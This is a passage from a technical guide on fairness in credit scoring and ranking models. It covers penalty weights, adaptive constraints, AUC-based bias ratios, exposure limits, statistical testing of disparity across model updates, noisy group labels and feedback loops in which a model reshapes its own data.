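Most of those runs, though, served only to get closer to the limit. The model with 25.3% active already met it, and its accuracy on the training data was 99.97%, compared with 99.99% for the final model. The final model is slightly over the limit, so the one with 46.9% active would be the better choice if the limit were strict. Whether to search further depends on how much accuracy is lost by staying too far below the limit, and here the loss was almost nothing.

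Bisection also works only if some weight gives the desired result. In the cosine example, the search would converge to a weight of 1 while disparity kept switching between 0 and 1.

Developers also can't expect to reuse a weight across datasets or definitions of fairness. Taturyan and colleagues had to choose a separate range of weights for each dataset and each definition. On the income data, their nonzero weights ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 for equal rates of positive predictions, and from 0.02 to 0.3 for equal true-positive rates.

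With several groups, the developer needs a penalty weight for each. Nakamoto and colleagues drew sets of weights at random and kept the one with the best score. They tried 30 versions of the score, using ten weights on fairness and three ways of combining the groups. They ended up with only five distinct sets of penalty weights, so changing the score's weight on fairness often made no difference to the model.

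### When more data helps and more weight doesn't

Sometimes disparity stays high at every weight the developer tries. Yadav and colleagues divided web pages into groups by a quality score and trained a ranking system to give each group exposure in proportion to its relevance. A heavy enough weight brought disparity close to zero with two groups. With seven groups and the same number of clicks, substantial disparity remained at the heaviest weight they tried, but more clicks solved the problem.

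They attribute this to having too little data for each group. A penalty acts on the disparity the developer estimates from the training data. If that estimate is poor, a heavier weight makes the system fit the estimate more closely without reducing the real disparity much.

In another test, simulated users who looked at an irrelevant page clicked on it 10% of the time. Disparity then stayed above zero at every weight, even with about three times as much click data. It fell only after Yadav and colleagues estimated how common these mistaken clicks were and corrected the disparity formula for them. If disparity levels off as the weight rises, a developer should therefore check the data and the measure before raising the weight further.

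### Choosing and reporting a weight

A bank with no particular limit on bias can set the weight by deciding how much AUC it would give up for a given drop in the bias ratio. If it would give up 0.01 of AUC to lower the ratio by 0.005, the weight is 0.01 / 0.005 = 2.

People may find it easier to think in proportions. The score that Nakamoto and colleagues use to choose weights divides the gap by the gap of the unpenalised model. It divides the loss of accuracy by the unpenalised model's margin over 0.5. With a weight of α on the first and 1 − α on the second, this is equivalent to

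λ = α/(1 − α) × (unpenalised accuracy − 0.5) ÷ unpenalised disparity

In the three-candidate example, the unpenalised choice is P, with an accuracy of 0.92 and a bias ratio of 0.063. Equal weights penalise bias more heavily than they appear to, since they correspond to a λ of about 6.6, and the bank would buy R. If P's bias ratio had been 0.01, equal weights would correspond to a λ of 42. A bank that keeps α the same in every round therefore changes λ from round to round, and it loses the bound on the total rise in disparity because that bound requires a fixed λ.

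Putting all this together, the bank could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the disparity measure and the shape of the penalty before training. Avoid a squared penalty if small gaps matter, and a signed one if overshooting does.
2. Agree on a price and write it down as a trade, such as 0.01 of AUC for 0.005 of bias ratio. If the people involved can't agree on a price but can agree on a maximum, use a constraint instead.
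3. Train one model with no penalty, and work out how the constant scorer would do. These show what the bank gets if it ignores disparity and if it ignores accuracy.
4. Train models at the agreed weight and at several others, each two or three times the last. Where the results jump, try some weights in between. If the model at the agreed weight is close to the constant scorer, look for better candidates or reconsider the price.
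5. Compare the models on applicants who played no part in the fitting, and measure the chosen one again on a further set, with a margin of error for each group.
6. Publish the weight together with the units of both measures, the penalty formula, the group AUCs and the results at the other weights. If someone later sets a limit, the bank can do what Yadav and colleagues do, which is to discard every model over the limit and keep the most useful of the rest.
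7. In the next round, run the comparison again with the new candidates, and report the new scorer's disparity next to the old scorer's on the same applicants.

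## Enforcing a limit in training and at each round

A bank that has agreed on a maximum bias ratio can build the limit into training, so that new scorers tend to comply, and can reject any scorer that exceeds it when choosing one for the next round. The bank needs the second check because a scorer that met the limit in training can exceed it on new applicants. Better training still helps, since it gives the bank better scorers to choose from.

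### Adjusting the weight during training

To adjust the penalty weight λ during training, the software compares the disparity D with the limit ε after each step and sets

new λ = max(0, λ + η(D − ε))

Here η is the step size, and the weight λ never drops below zero. An ordinary training step then updates the model to reduce error plus λ times disparity. Developers usually start λ at zero. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero.

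Take the dial from the earlier example, where the error is (1 − x)², the disparity is x² and the limit is 0.25. The right answer is x = 0.5, with a weight of 1. Suppose training starts at x = 1, the most accurate setting, with η = 2, and that each step moves x by a tenth of the slope of the penalised total:

| Step | Weight | Disparity | Weight, damped | Disparity, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
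| 1 | 1.50 | 0.49 | 3.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 0.23 | 1.14 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1.35 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 1.04 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 13 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Without damping, disparity reaches the limit by step 2, but by then the weight has built up to almost twice its correct value. The weight comes down only while disparity is below the limit, so disparity keeps falling, to 0.14, and the model loses more accuracy than the limit requires. The weight then falls too far, and at step 13 disparity is slightly over the limit. These swings die out, but they may not with a much larger step size or noisy estimates of disparity.

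Damping adds a term for the current violation, so the model trains with a weight of λ + κ(D − ε), where κ is the damping coefficient (2 in the table). The extra weight makes the first correction stronger and disappears as soon as disparity is back at the limit. Engineers call the combination of λ and the damping term a PI controller. In the cosine example, where the undamped method fails, Ramirez and colleagues reached the correct solution for limits from 0.1 to 0.8 with a large enough damping coefficient.

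They also mention a useful warning sign. If the weight never stops growing, the model probably can't meet the limit at all.

The method needs changes when there are thousands of limits. A search engine might want a separate limit for every query, but if it sees each query only once in training, it updates each weight only once. *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a second model to predict each weight from a description of the query. If that model is too simple to handle every limit separately, it tends to enforce averages of the limits.

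### Limits on group AUCs

A limit of 0.05 on the bias ratio amounts to two constraints, because each group's AUC must be at least 95% of the other group's. Each constraint gets its own weight.

The number of correctly ordered pairs, like the number of errors, jumps as the model changes, so developers train on a smooth function of the score difference in each pair. In *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints*, Yao, Lin and Yang (2022) maximise AUC under several kinds of AUC-based limits. They rewrite the task as a min-max problem, where some variables are chosen to minimise an objective and others to maximise it, and solve it using small random samples of the data.

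The smooth version can differ a lot from the real one. Suppose a scorer puts every pair in the right order, with a margin of 3 points in group a and 1 point in group b. Both group AUCs are 1, so the real bias ratio is 0. If the developer uses the logistic function, a common choice, the smooth AUCs are 0.95 and 0.73, and the smooth bias ratio is 0.23. The bank should therefore check the real bias ratio after training, whatever the training software reports.

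*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* uses a stricter set of limits that also covers comparisons between groups. With two groups there are four AUCs, one for each combination of the positive case's group and the negative case's group. The paper requires that none of the four be higher than the overall AUC. Because the overall AUC is a weighted average of the four, one could fall below it only if another rose above it, so the limits force all four to be equal.

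The scorer for the six applicants in the first example fails this test. Its AUC is 1 for three of the combinations and 0.5 for pairs within group b, and its overall AUC is 0.89. Exact compliance requires all four AUCs to be equal. Few real scorers meet that requirement, so in practice a developer would allow some slack.

### Exposure limits as a linear programme

Exposure is easier to control, because a site can write the whole problem as a linear programme and solve it exactly with standard software. Singh and Joachims do this by choosing probabilities instead of a single ranking. For every applicant i and position j, they choose P(i, j), the probability that applicant i appears in position j. Six applicants need 36 of these. The programme maximises the sum of

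relevance(i) × P(i, j) × v(j)

over all applicants and positions, where v(j) is the attention that position j gets. Each applicant's probabilities must add up to 1, and so must each position's. The fairness limit is one more linear condition, for instance that the two groups have equal average exposure, or that their averages differ by at most 0.05.

The site then has to turn the table of probabilities into actual lists. By the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem, any such table is a mixture of ordinary rankings, and six applicants need at most 26. The hiring example needs only two. Half the time the site uses the order man, woman, woman, man, woman, man, and half the time it swaps the men's and women's positions. Both groups then have an average exposure of 0.55, compared with 0.71 and 0.39 when the site sorts by relevance. The list loses only about 0.4% of its usefulness to employers.

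That loss is small because the applicants are almost equally relevant. If the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the programme would produce the same mixture, and about half the places would go to people hardly any employer wanted.

The limit holds on average over many draws, but a single list may violate it. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same order.

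### Building the limit into the model

A linear programme takes each applicant's relevance as an input, and a site usually has to predict it. Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems*, put the programme inside the model. A neural network predicts relevance, the programme turns the predictions into a fair mixture of rankings, and training compares that mixture with the best fair mixture for the true relevances. Most small changes in the predictions leave the programme's solution unchanged, but some make it jump, so they too train on a smooth substitute.

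They developed this because a penalty in the training loss applies only to an average over queries. If men get 0.2 more exposure than women in one search and 0.2 less in the next, the gaps cancel and the penalty is zero. A developer could prevent this by penalising the size of each gap before averaging, but small gaps in some searches could still offset a large gap in another. When Kotary and colleagues tested two penalty methods, heavier penalty weights did not consistently lead to smaller gaps, and neither method kept every query within the limit.

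Their own method did, on lists of 20 loan applicants and 20 web pages, and its rankings were also more useful. It can give this guarantee for new queries because exposure depends only on positions and groups, and the site knows both when it makes the list. If exposure has to match relevance, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the relevance estimates. The main drawback is the time needed to solve a linear programme for every list, which increases with the length of the list.

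Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, extend the idea to other kinds of prediction. Their final layer takes a batch of raw predictions and replaces them with the closest predictions that satisfy the limits. They compared it with the same correction applied only after training, and with penalties of various weights. In one test, a model predicted employees' wages under ten limits on its average error for different groups:

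| Method | Limits met | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness layer | 10 of 10 | 0.0834 |
| Correction after training | 10 of 10 | 0.0838 |
| Penalty, weight 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| Penalty, weight 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |

The "strict penalty" used a very large weight to make the model likely to meet the limits. On small-business loans the model did meet them, but it gave every business the same prediction and its AUC fell by about 45%. In detecting smiles in photographs, the model trained with the strict penalty was right about 50% of the time, while the model with the layer was right 81% to 92% of the time. Tuning the penalty's weight did not improve on the strict penalty for the photographs, because only very large weights met the limits in validation.

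The photograph tests may be especially hard for penalties to pass, because the groups' average raw outputs could differ by only 0.001. But in a test on 32 artificial datasets with a looser limit of 0.05, the tuned penalty still often exceeded the limit on new data. In one setting it exceeded the limit 11 times, and in seven of those cases the gap was at least about seven times the limit. The layer did worse than other methods on six to eight datasets where the limits were tight.

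A bank can't use this layer to control its bias ratio, though, because the layer equalises average predictions. With two groups and no other limits, the closest predictions that meet the limit are the original ones plus a constant for each group. Adding a constant doesn't change the order within each group, so both group AUCs stay the same. More generally, no layer can guarantee a group AUC for new applicants, because the AUC depends on who will repay, which the bank doesn't know yet.

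### Choosing a scorer at each round

However the bank trained its candidates, it can choose among them in the same way:

1. List the candidates, including the option of changing nothing.
2. Measure the accuracy and bias ratio of each on the same applicants, none of whom played a part in training.
3. Discard every candidate that breaks the limit.
4. Choose the most accurate of the rest.
5. Keep the old scorer and a record of the rejected candidates, so that someone else can repeat the comparison.

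The result depends heavily on how the bank words its limit. Here are four rules for a bank that starts with a bias ratio of 0.05:

| Rule | Highest permitted ratio after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| No increase from one round to the next | 0.05 |
| At most 0.005 above the original scorer | 0.055 |
| Fixed ceiling of 0.08 | 0.08 |
| At most 0.005 above the previous scorer | 0.10 |

Even an allowance as small as 0.005 doubles the bank's bias ratio in ten rounds if the bank uses all of it every time. A bank that wants some flexibility in each round should add a ceiling or measure the allowance from the original scorer.

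Medical statisticians call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. A new drug can be approved if it is at most slightly worse than an existing one, and the next drug can be slightly worse than that. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in updates to medical software. In its simulations, performance regularly deteriorated under simple approval policies, including one that compares each update with the original model and one that compares it with the current model.

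Comparing with the original has a drawback too, because it doesn't protect improvements. A bank that got its ratio down from 0.05 to 0.02 could let it rise to 0.055 in a single round.

A strict non-increase constraint protects every improvement, but it can block a change that would have led to a later improvement. In Fong and colleagues' random forest run, either this constraint or a ceiling of 0.08 would have stopped the purchase that raised the bias ratio to 0.148, although the next purchase reversed the rise. The bank could avoid this by treating the two features as one candidate. It could also buy the first feature and keep using the old scorer until it has the second, since the limit applies to the scorer in use.

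I think a fixed ceiling is the better default for most banks, and the non-increase constraint is better for those that have promised disparity won't increase. A ceiling is easier to explain, and it doesn't hold the bank for years to a limit set by one unusually good round.

### When nothing is within the limit

Unlike a non-increase constraint, a fixed ceiling can rule out even the current scorer, for instance if the applicant pool has changed enough to push the scorer's bias ratio above the ceiling.

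The bank should first check whether it can meet the limit at all. It can train one model to minimize disparity while keeping AUC above some minimum, such as 0.70. If even that model exceeds the limit, changing the penalty weight won't help, and the bank needs different data, features or another type of model.

*Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) combines existing rankers at random to give two groups of users equally useful lists. A quicker check for rankings is to see which group each ranker favours, because if every ranker favours men, so does every mixture of them. If one ranker has a gap of 0.04 in favour of men and another has a gap of 0.02 in favour of women, using the first a third of the time and the second two-thirds of the time brings the average gap to zero. A site that can't find a compliant mixture should therefore look for a ranker that favours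 the other group, which it could train by giving more weight to the users who get worse lists.

Some limits are impossible for any ranking to meet. Suppose exposure must be proportional to relevance, and the three men in a list are on average twice as relevant as the three women. Even in the top three places, the men get only 1.8 times as much exposure as the women. Singh and Joachims suggest adding more items to the list, either from neither group or from the more relevant one, to widen the range of possible exposures.

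A bank may also be able to add noise to a new feature for one group, as in noisy fairAUC. If no option meets the limit and the bank must still make loans, it can use the scorer with the smallest violation. It should record this as a breach, with a reason and an end date, and not raise the limit to fit. If the limit is set by law, the bank may not be allowed to do this, and loan officers may have to decide by hand for a while.

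### From training data to new applicants

Narasimhan and colleagues measured how much worse a classifier can meet fairness limits on new data than on its training data. They trained a classifier to predict which of 1,994 American communities had high crime rates. They defined 535 overlapping groups of communities by racial make-up and required that no group's error rate be more than 1 percentage point above the overall rate. With their most flexible method, at least 95% of the groups met the limit on the training data with about 2 points to spare. On new data, the group at the 95th percentile exceeded the limit by about 5 points.

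They saw a similar pattern in web search, where they limited the difference between two groups' ranking errors to 0.25 for each query. At the 90th percentile of queries, the difference exceeded this limit by 0.04 in training and by 0.20 on new queries. The constraint still helped, since an unconstrained model exceeded the limit by 0.28, but the training figure was a poor guide to the results on new queries.

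The smallest groups in the crime data had only about 20 communities, so a flexible model can easily fit their peculiarities. A bank with two large groups should have less trouble, but even then the error in its measurements on held-out applicants is often larger than the change it is looking for.

### How precise is a group AUC?

Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error of an AUC in 1982. If A is the AUC, and there are m positive and n negative cases, the square of the standard error is

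[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (mn)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random positive cases both outscore the same negative one, and Q₂ the chance that one positive case outscores two negative ones. They come into the formula because pairs that share a person aren't independent.

Suppose group b has an AUC of 0.76, measured on 150 people who defaulted and 450 who repaid. For this calculation, let default be the positive outcome, as is usual for a risk score. Then Q₁ is 0.613, Q₂ is 0.656 and A² is 0.578, so the formula gives

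(0.18 + 5.26 + 35.36) ÷ 67,500 = 0.0006

and the standard error is the square root of that, about 0.025. (With repayment as the positive outcome it would be 0.020, because the formula makes assumptions about the shape of the score distributions.) The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the true AUC could easily be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.81.

Errors in both groups' AUCs contribute to the error in the bias ratio. If group a has an AUC of 0.80, measured on 500 defaulters and 1,500 repayers, the standard error of that AUC is about 0.013. The bias ratio is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.034. On this evidence, the bank can't be sure that the groups differ, let alone enforce an allowance of 0.005. To reduce the standard error to 0.005, it would need about 47 times as many people, including about 28,000 in group b.

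### Testing the change between two scorers

A non-increase constraint depends on the difference between two scorers, and the bank can measure this difference more precisely by testing both on the same people. An applicant who is hard for one scorer to rank is usually hard for the other, so much of the error cancels. If the two measured ratios have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is about 0.015, compared with 0.048 for separate samples.

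A paired bootstrap estimates this error without a formula:

1. Take the held-out applicants and draw a new sample of the same size from them, with replacement. Draw separately within each group and outcome, so that the numbers of defaulters and repayers stay fixed.
2. Compute the bias ratios of the old and the new scorer on this sample, and subtract the old from the new.
3. Repeat 2,000 times and sort the differences.
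4. Take the 1,900th value as an upper bound on the increase, with roughly 95% confidence.

The bank then has to decide how to treat a scorer when the data are inconclusive. If it rejects a scorer only when the data clearly show an increase, many small increases will pass, particularly when the sample is small. If it accepts a scorer only when the upper bound is below the allowance, it will reject many harmless ones. With a standard error of 0.015, the upper bound is about 0.025 above the measured change, so with an allowance of 0.005, the measured change would have to be a *fall* of at least 0.02.

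For a bank that has promised no increase in disparity, the second approach matches that promise. It is strict, but more data makes it less so. A bank that changes nothing always passes, because the difference is then exactly zero in every sample.

The bootstrap is less reliable when the two groups are almost level, because the bias ratio is positive whichever group is ahead. In that case the bank should also look at the change in each group's AUC, which doesn't have this problem.

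### Repeated tests

Each test has some chance of passing a scorer it should reject. Suppose the bank runs one test a round with a 5% error rate, and each candidate scorer is just bad enough that the test should reject it. Over ten rounds, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The chance is higher if the bank tests several candidates in each round.

The simplest correction divides the error rate by the number of planned tests, so with ten tests, each would use 0.5%. In the example, this raises the upper bound from 0.025 to about 0.039 above the measured change, which makes it even harder for a good scorer to pass.

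Feng and colleagues tried less wasteful corrections, based partly on alpha-investing, in which the developer starts with an allowance for errors, uses part of it on each test and regains some with each approval. Their policies limited either the expected number or the proportion of bad approvals. In simulations, these policies controlled bio-creep while still approving most useful updates. The simulations assumed that patients didn't change over time and dealt with accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to disparity.

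Their policies also test each update only on data that arrived after the developer proposed it. A bank can do something similar by choosing a candidate on one set of applicants and confirming the choice on a newer set. Under the definition in the first example, defaults take two years to show up, so even the newer set will be at least two years old.

### Wrong group labels

All these checks depend on the bank knowing which group each person belongs to. But lenders often have to guess, for example from names and addresses, and random mistakes in those guesses usually make the groups look more alike than they are.

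Suppose the true group AUCs are 0.80 and 0.76, and the AUC is 0.78 for pairs with one person from each group. If a random 10% of the people labelled as each group really belong to the other, only 81% of the pairs labelled as group b consist of two members of group b. The measured AUCs would be about 0.796 and 0.764, and the measured bias ratio would be 0.04 instead of 0.05. A bank with a ceiling of 0.045 would therefore pass its own check even though its true bias ratio is above the ceiling.

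*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* gives a bound on this kind of error. If a scorer meets the AUC limits with the recorded labels, it can violate them by at most γ with the true labels. Here γ is the largest difference, over all sets of pairs, between a set's probability under the recorded groups and its probability under the true groups. In the worst case, γ in the example is 0.19, the share of pairs with at least one wrong label. A bound that high is far too loose to be reassuring.

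The paper's method therefore trains the model to meet the limits for every possible set of groups within a distance γ of the recorded ones. Narasimhan and colleagues use a related method with a separate constraint for each plausible assignment of people to groups. In their test on income records, the average violation for the true groups stayed at or below 0.015 even when half the group labels were wrong. The model's error rate rose from 14.7% with a tenth of the labels wrong to 18.9% with half wrong. Both methods need an estimate of how often the labels are wrong, so the bank would have to check a sample, for example by asking customers.

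### Tying the tolerance to the noise

Since no bank can enforce a limit more precisely than it can measure disparity, it might set the limit according to the measurement error. Taturyan and colleagues do this in their work on job and film recommendations. They measure the gap between women and men under an ordinary ranker, calculate its standard error, and set

tolerance = multiplier × 2 × standard error

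With a multiplier of 1, the ranking may have a gap about as large as chance alone could produce.

They apply this separately to each category of items, because gaps in different categories can cancel out and leave an overall gap of zero. On a simulated job site with biased records, the overall gap stayed close to zero while women got worse recommendations for managerial jobs and men got worse ones for administrative jobs. A bank could have the same problem with mortgages and car loans, but checking each type of loan separately leaves fewer people in each check, which makes the measured gaps noisier.

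A tolerance that matches the noise can be too tight to meet. On film ratings, Taturyan and colleagues also set a target for each genre at 90% of the usefulness it had under the ordinary ranker. They split the users at random ten times. With a multiplier of 1, no mixture of their 19 rankers met all the conditions in any split, but with a multiplier of 2, in each split, some mixture did.

For the bank, this formula would give a tolerance of about 0.07, twice the standard error of 0.034. This tolerance reflects how precisely the bank can measure disparity with 2,600 applicants, but it is a poor way to decide how much disparity is acceptable. The limit would be looser for groups the bank has less data about, and a bank that wanted a loose limit could simply collect less. If the bank has promised 0.05 but can only measure to within 0.07, it should keep 0.05 as its limit and use the formula to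 work out how much more data it needs. It would need about twice as many applicants just to bring the tolerance down to 0.05.

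## When the ranking changes the data it is next trained on

More applicants would make the bank's measurements more precise, but those measurements would still describe people who applied before the new scorer went live. The scorer can change who applies next, what their files contain and which outcomes the bank sees.

Suppose group b has ten people who will repay and ten who will default, and the scorer ranks the repayer above the defaulter in 77 of the 100 possible pairs, for an AUC of 0.77. Group a's AUC is 0.80, so the bias ratio is 1 − 0.77/0.80, or about 0.04, which is within the bank's limit of 0.05. After the bank launches the scorer, Gus, a repayer in group b who outscores seven of the ten defaulters, just misses the cut-off and gets no loan. A year later his file has nothing new in it, his score has dropped, and he outscores only one defaulter. This lowers group b's AUC to 0.71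 and raises the bias ratio to 0.11, with no change to the scorer.

The bank may not notice, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it turns Gus down again, none of his pairs enter its records.

A ranking can also change who stays. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a platform with 495 users from one group and 505 from another. In each round, 40% of the first group and 50% of the second get a recommendation. Users who don't get one leave, and the platform replaces them with newcomers who resemble its current users. On average, the first group's share falls from almost half to about a quarter in ten rounds.

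Researchers call this kind of loop performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two goals. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. In general, neither property implies the other, and neither definition includes fairness.

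### Stable and unfair

Jin and colleagues give an example in which retraining produces a stable model only after one group has left. A platform predicts a single number for all users. The right number is 1 for group a, which has 70% of the users, and 0 for group b. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.7, which gives group a an error of 0.09 and group b an error of 0.49. Group b then loses users in proportion to the difference between the two errors, and the platform retrains on the remaining users. Group b's share falls from 30% to 26%, then to 21%, and reaches zero in the sixth round. The final model is stable and has no error, because only group a is left.

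In another example, people qualify if their true score is at least 0.5, but they can raise their scores without becoming better qualified. Members of group a can add 20% of the cut-off to their scores, and members of group b only 1%. Before launch, a cut-off of 0.5 classifies everyone in both groups correctly, so it would meet any limit on the accuracy gap. After launch, accuracy falls to 90% in group a and 99.5% in group b. The institution retrains, and because group a is larger, the cut-off rises until it settles at 0.625. Accuracy is then 100% in group a and 88% in group b.

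The bias ratio would miss this completely, since both group AUCs stay at 1.

### Penalties and weights that unsettle the loop

The obvious remedy, adding a fairness penalty each time the model is retrained, can invalidate the proof that retraining will settle down. A common penalty is the variance of the groups' losses, which is zero when the losses are equal. Jin and colleagues examine it with a model that has one parameter, θ. Group a's loss is (1 + θ)² and group b's is (1 − 2θ)². The losses are equal at θ = 0, where both are 1, and at θ = 2, where both are 9, so the penalty is zero at both values and rises to a hump between them. With a weight of 0.6, the hump is big enough to stop the whole objective from being bowl-shaped, which the proof requires. Retraining may still settle without the proof, but Jin and colleagues also report tests in which it didn't.

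Giving groups different weights in training can also go wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst mixture of groups within some distance of the current mixture. In one example, the right prediction is 1 for group a and −1 for group b, and higher predictions attract more of group a. Group a starts at 40% of the population, but training for the worst mixture treats it as 60%, so the model predicts 0.2. Group a then actually grows to 60% and is the better-served group, so the next round favours group b and the model predicts −0.2. The model keeps alternating between these two predictions forever.

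Ordinary retraining would have stayed at −0.2 from the first round. The gap between the groups' losses is 0.8 in every round with either method, and the reweighting only changes which group has the higher loss.

### Squaring the losses

Jin and colleagues propose penalising each group's squared loss instead of the difference between groups. The model minimises

overall loss + ρ × sum over groups of (group's share × group's loss²)

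where ρ is the penalty weight. Squaring makes training pay more attention to groups with large losses. With ρ = 1, each person in a group with a loss of 0.3 counts 1.6 times, and each person in a group with a loss of 0.1 counts 1.2 times. Equal losses of 9 now bring a heavy penalty, and the objective keeps its bowl shape if the original loss had one.

One variant squares each person's loss, so the developer doesn't need to know anyone's group. Another drops the penalty and weights each group based on its loss in the previous round.

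They prove that the loop settles on a single stable model if

ε × (1 + β̃/γ) < 1

ε measures how strongly the data change in response to the model, γ measures how curved the loss is, and β̃ measures how quickly the slope of the fair objective can change. β̃ grows with the penalty weight ρ. If all the other constants in the formula for β̃ are 1, training is guaranteed to settle for ε up to about 0.17 when ρ is 1, but only up to about 0.045 when ρ is 5. With a heavier penalty, the guarantee therefore holds only if people react less to the model.

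The fairness guarantee covers two groups whose members stay alike while the groups' shares change. It assumes that the larger group always has the lower loss, and that a wider gap in losses always leads to a wider gap in shares. Under those assumptions, raising ρ never widens the final gap in losses. The paper also shows that, for small weights, the reduction in this gap is proportional to the product of the two shares, which is 0.25 for equal groups and 0.0475 for a 95–5 split. Other things being equal, the same light penalty therefore reduces the gap about a fifth as much once one group has shrunk to 5% as it would with equal groups, which is a reason to apply it early.

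Both results are about where the loop ends up. Neither rules out a wider gap in some round along the way.

In a test with 10,000 artificial data points and 30 rounds, heavier weights led to smaller gaps. On a public credit dataset, the results were mixed. The group penalty and the reweighting changed the final gap between younger and older borrowers by no more than about 0.001, from a starting point near 0.047. The variant without group labels reduced it to roughly 0.03, and overall loss rose by a few per cent. Jin and colleagues simulated borrowers' reactions in these tests. The gap also narrowed with a small neural network, which the proof doesn't cover, but some runs were unstable.

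### When equal lending does harm

A constraint can also be met exactly and still leave the group it was meant to protect worse off. Liu and colleagues study a bank whose loans change borrowers' credit scores. In an invented example of their result, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, so a loan raises the expected score of anyone with more than a 67% chance of repaying. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it expects to profit only when the chance of repayment is above 80%.

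In group A, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 20% have a 70% chance and the rest have a 40% chance. In group B, 70% have a 90% chance and the rest a 40% chance. If the bank must lend to the same share of both groups, its most profitable choice depends on how large group A is:

| Rule | Group A's share of the population | Lending rate in A | Lending rate in B | Change in A's average score |
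|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | any | 20% | 70% | +10.5 |
| Equal rates | over 50% | 20% | 20% | +10.5 |
| Equal rates | 20% to 50% | 40% | 40% | +12 |
| Equal rates | under 20% | 70% | 70% | −6 |

Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal lending rates lowers group A's average score if A is a small enough part of the population and lending to A at group B's most profitable rate would lower that average. When A is small, a bank that must lend to both groups at the same rate loses less by making unprofitable loans in A than by giving up profitable ones in B. Maximising profit without this requirement never lowers A's average score, as long as every loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score.

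Requiring equal true-positive rates can cause the same kind of harm. It can also make the bank lend *less* to group A than it would without a constraint. This happens when the unconstrained bank lends to a smaller share of group A than of the other group, but approves a larger share of A's good borrowers. A penalty is no safer, because raising its weight moves the bank towards the constrained policy.

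The model covers a single step, and a refusal in it leaves a person's score unchanged, so it wouldn't capture what happened to Gus. Liu and colleagues also find that constraints do harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates how often group A repays.

They suggest instead maximising group A's average score while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. To do this, the bank has to know fairly accurately how loans affect scores.

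*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared constraints on decisions with constraints on outcomes in a simulation of 12,000 men and 12,000 women. The men started out richer and applied for loans more often. The simulated lender learned from experience, and its penalty weight rose while it violated a constraint and fell once it complied. Under a constraint on true-positive rates, the lender complied early, the weight dropped to its minimum, and the lender went back to maximising profit. Women gradually stopped applying, and the final wealth gap was 1,087, close to the 1,181 under a lender that ignored fairness.

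When the constraint applied to the wealth gap itself, the weight stayed active. The gap ended at 47, and the lender kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. The results varied a lot between runs, and the simulation fixed each person's chance of default in advance, so the exact numbers don't mean much. The mechanism is still plausible. An adaptive weight responds only to the quantity the developer chose, and it decreases when that quantity satisfies the constraint.

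### Paying back a shortfall

Websites that rank items get feedback far more often than lenders do. Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, use it to correct the ranking after every user. Their method, FairCo, sorts items by

estimated relevance + λ × accumulated shortfall of the item's group

To calculate each group's shortfall, the method divides the group's average exposure by its average relevance, subtracts the result from the best-served group's, and multiplies the difference by the number of users so far. The best-served group gets no correction because its shortfall is zero.

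Take two articles, one from a right-leaning source that 51% of users want to read and one from a left-leaning source that 49% want to read. First place gets attention of 1 and second place 0.63. With λ = 0.01, the ranking develops like this, where a positive gap favours the right-leaning article:

| User | In first place | Gap in this list | Accumulated gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
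| 2 | right | 0.67 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| 3 | right | 0.67 | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| 4 | left | −0.80 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| 5 | right | 0.67 | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| 6 | right | 0.67 | 2.56 | 0.43 |
| 7 | left | −0.80 | 1.76 | 0.25 |

After three users, the correction for the left-leaning article is just over 0.02, which is enough to make up the difference in relevance. From then on the two articles take turns. The accumulated gap never goes above about 2.7, so after 1,000 users the average gap is below 0.003.

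Morik and colleagues prove that the average always shrinks in this way. Estimated relevance lies between 0 and 1, so once a group's shortfall passes 1/λ, its correction is larger than any difference in relevance. The whole group then goes above the other, and the shortfall stops growing. Below 1/λ, one more list can add at most some fixed amount Δ. If the groups start level, the average gap after T users is therefore at most

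(1/λ + Δ) ÷ T

With λ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.8, the formula guarantees an average gap below 0.05 only after about 2,000 users, though in the example the gap falls below 0.05 after far fewer. A larger λ tightens the guarantee but can make the ranking swing back and forth.

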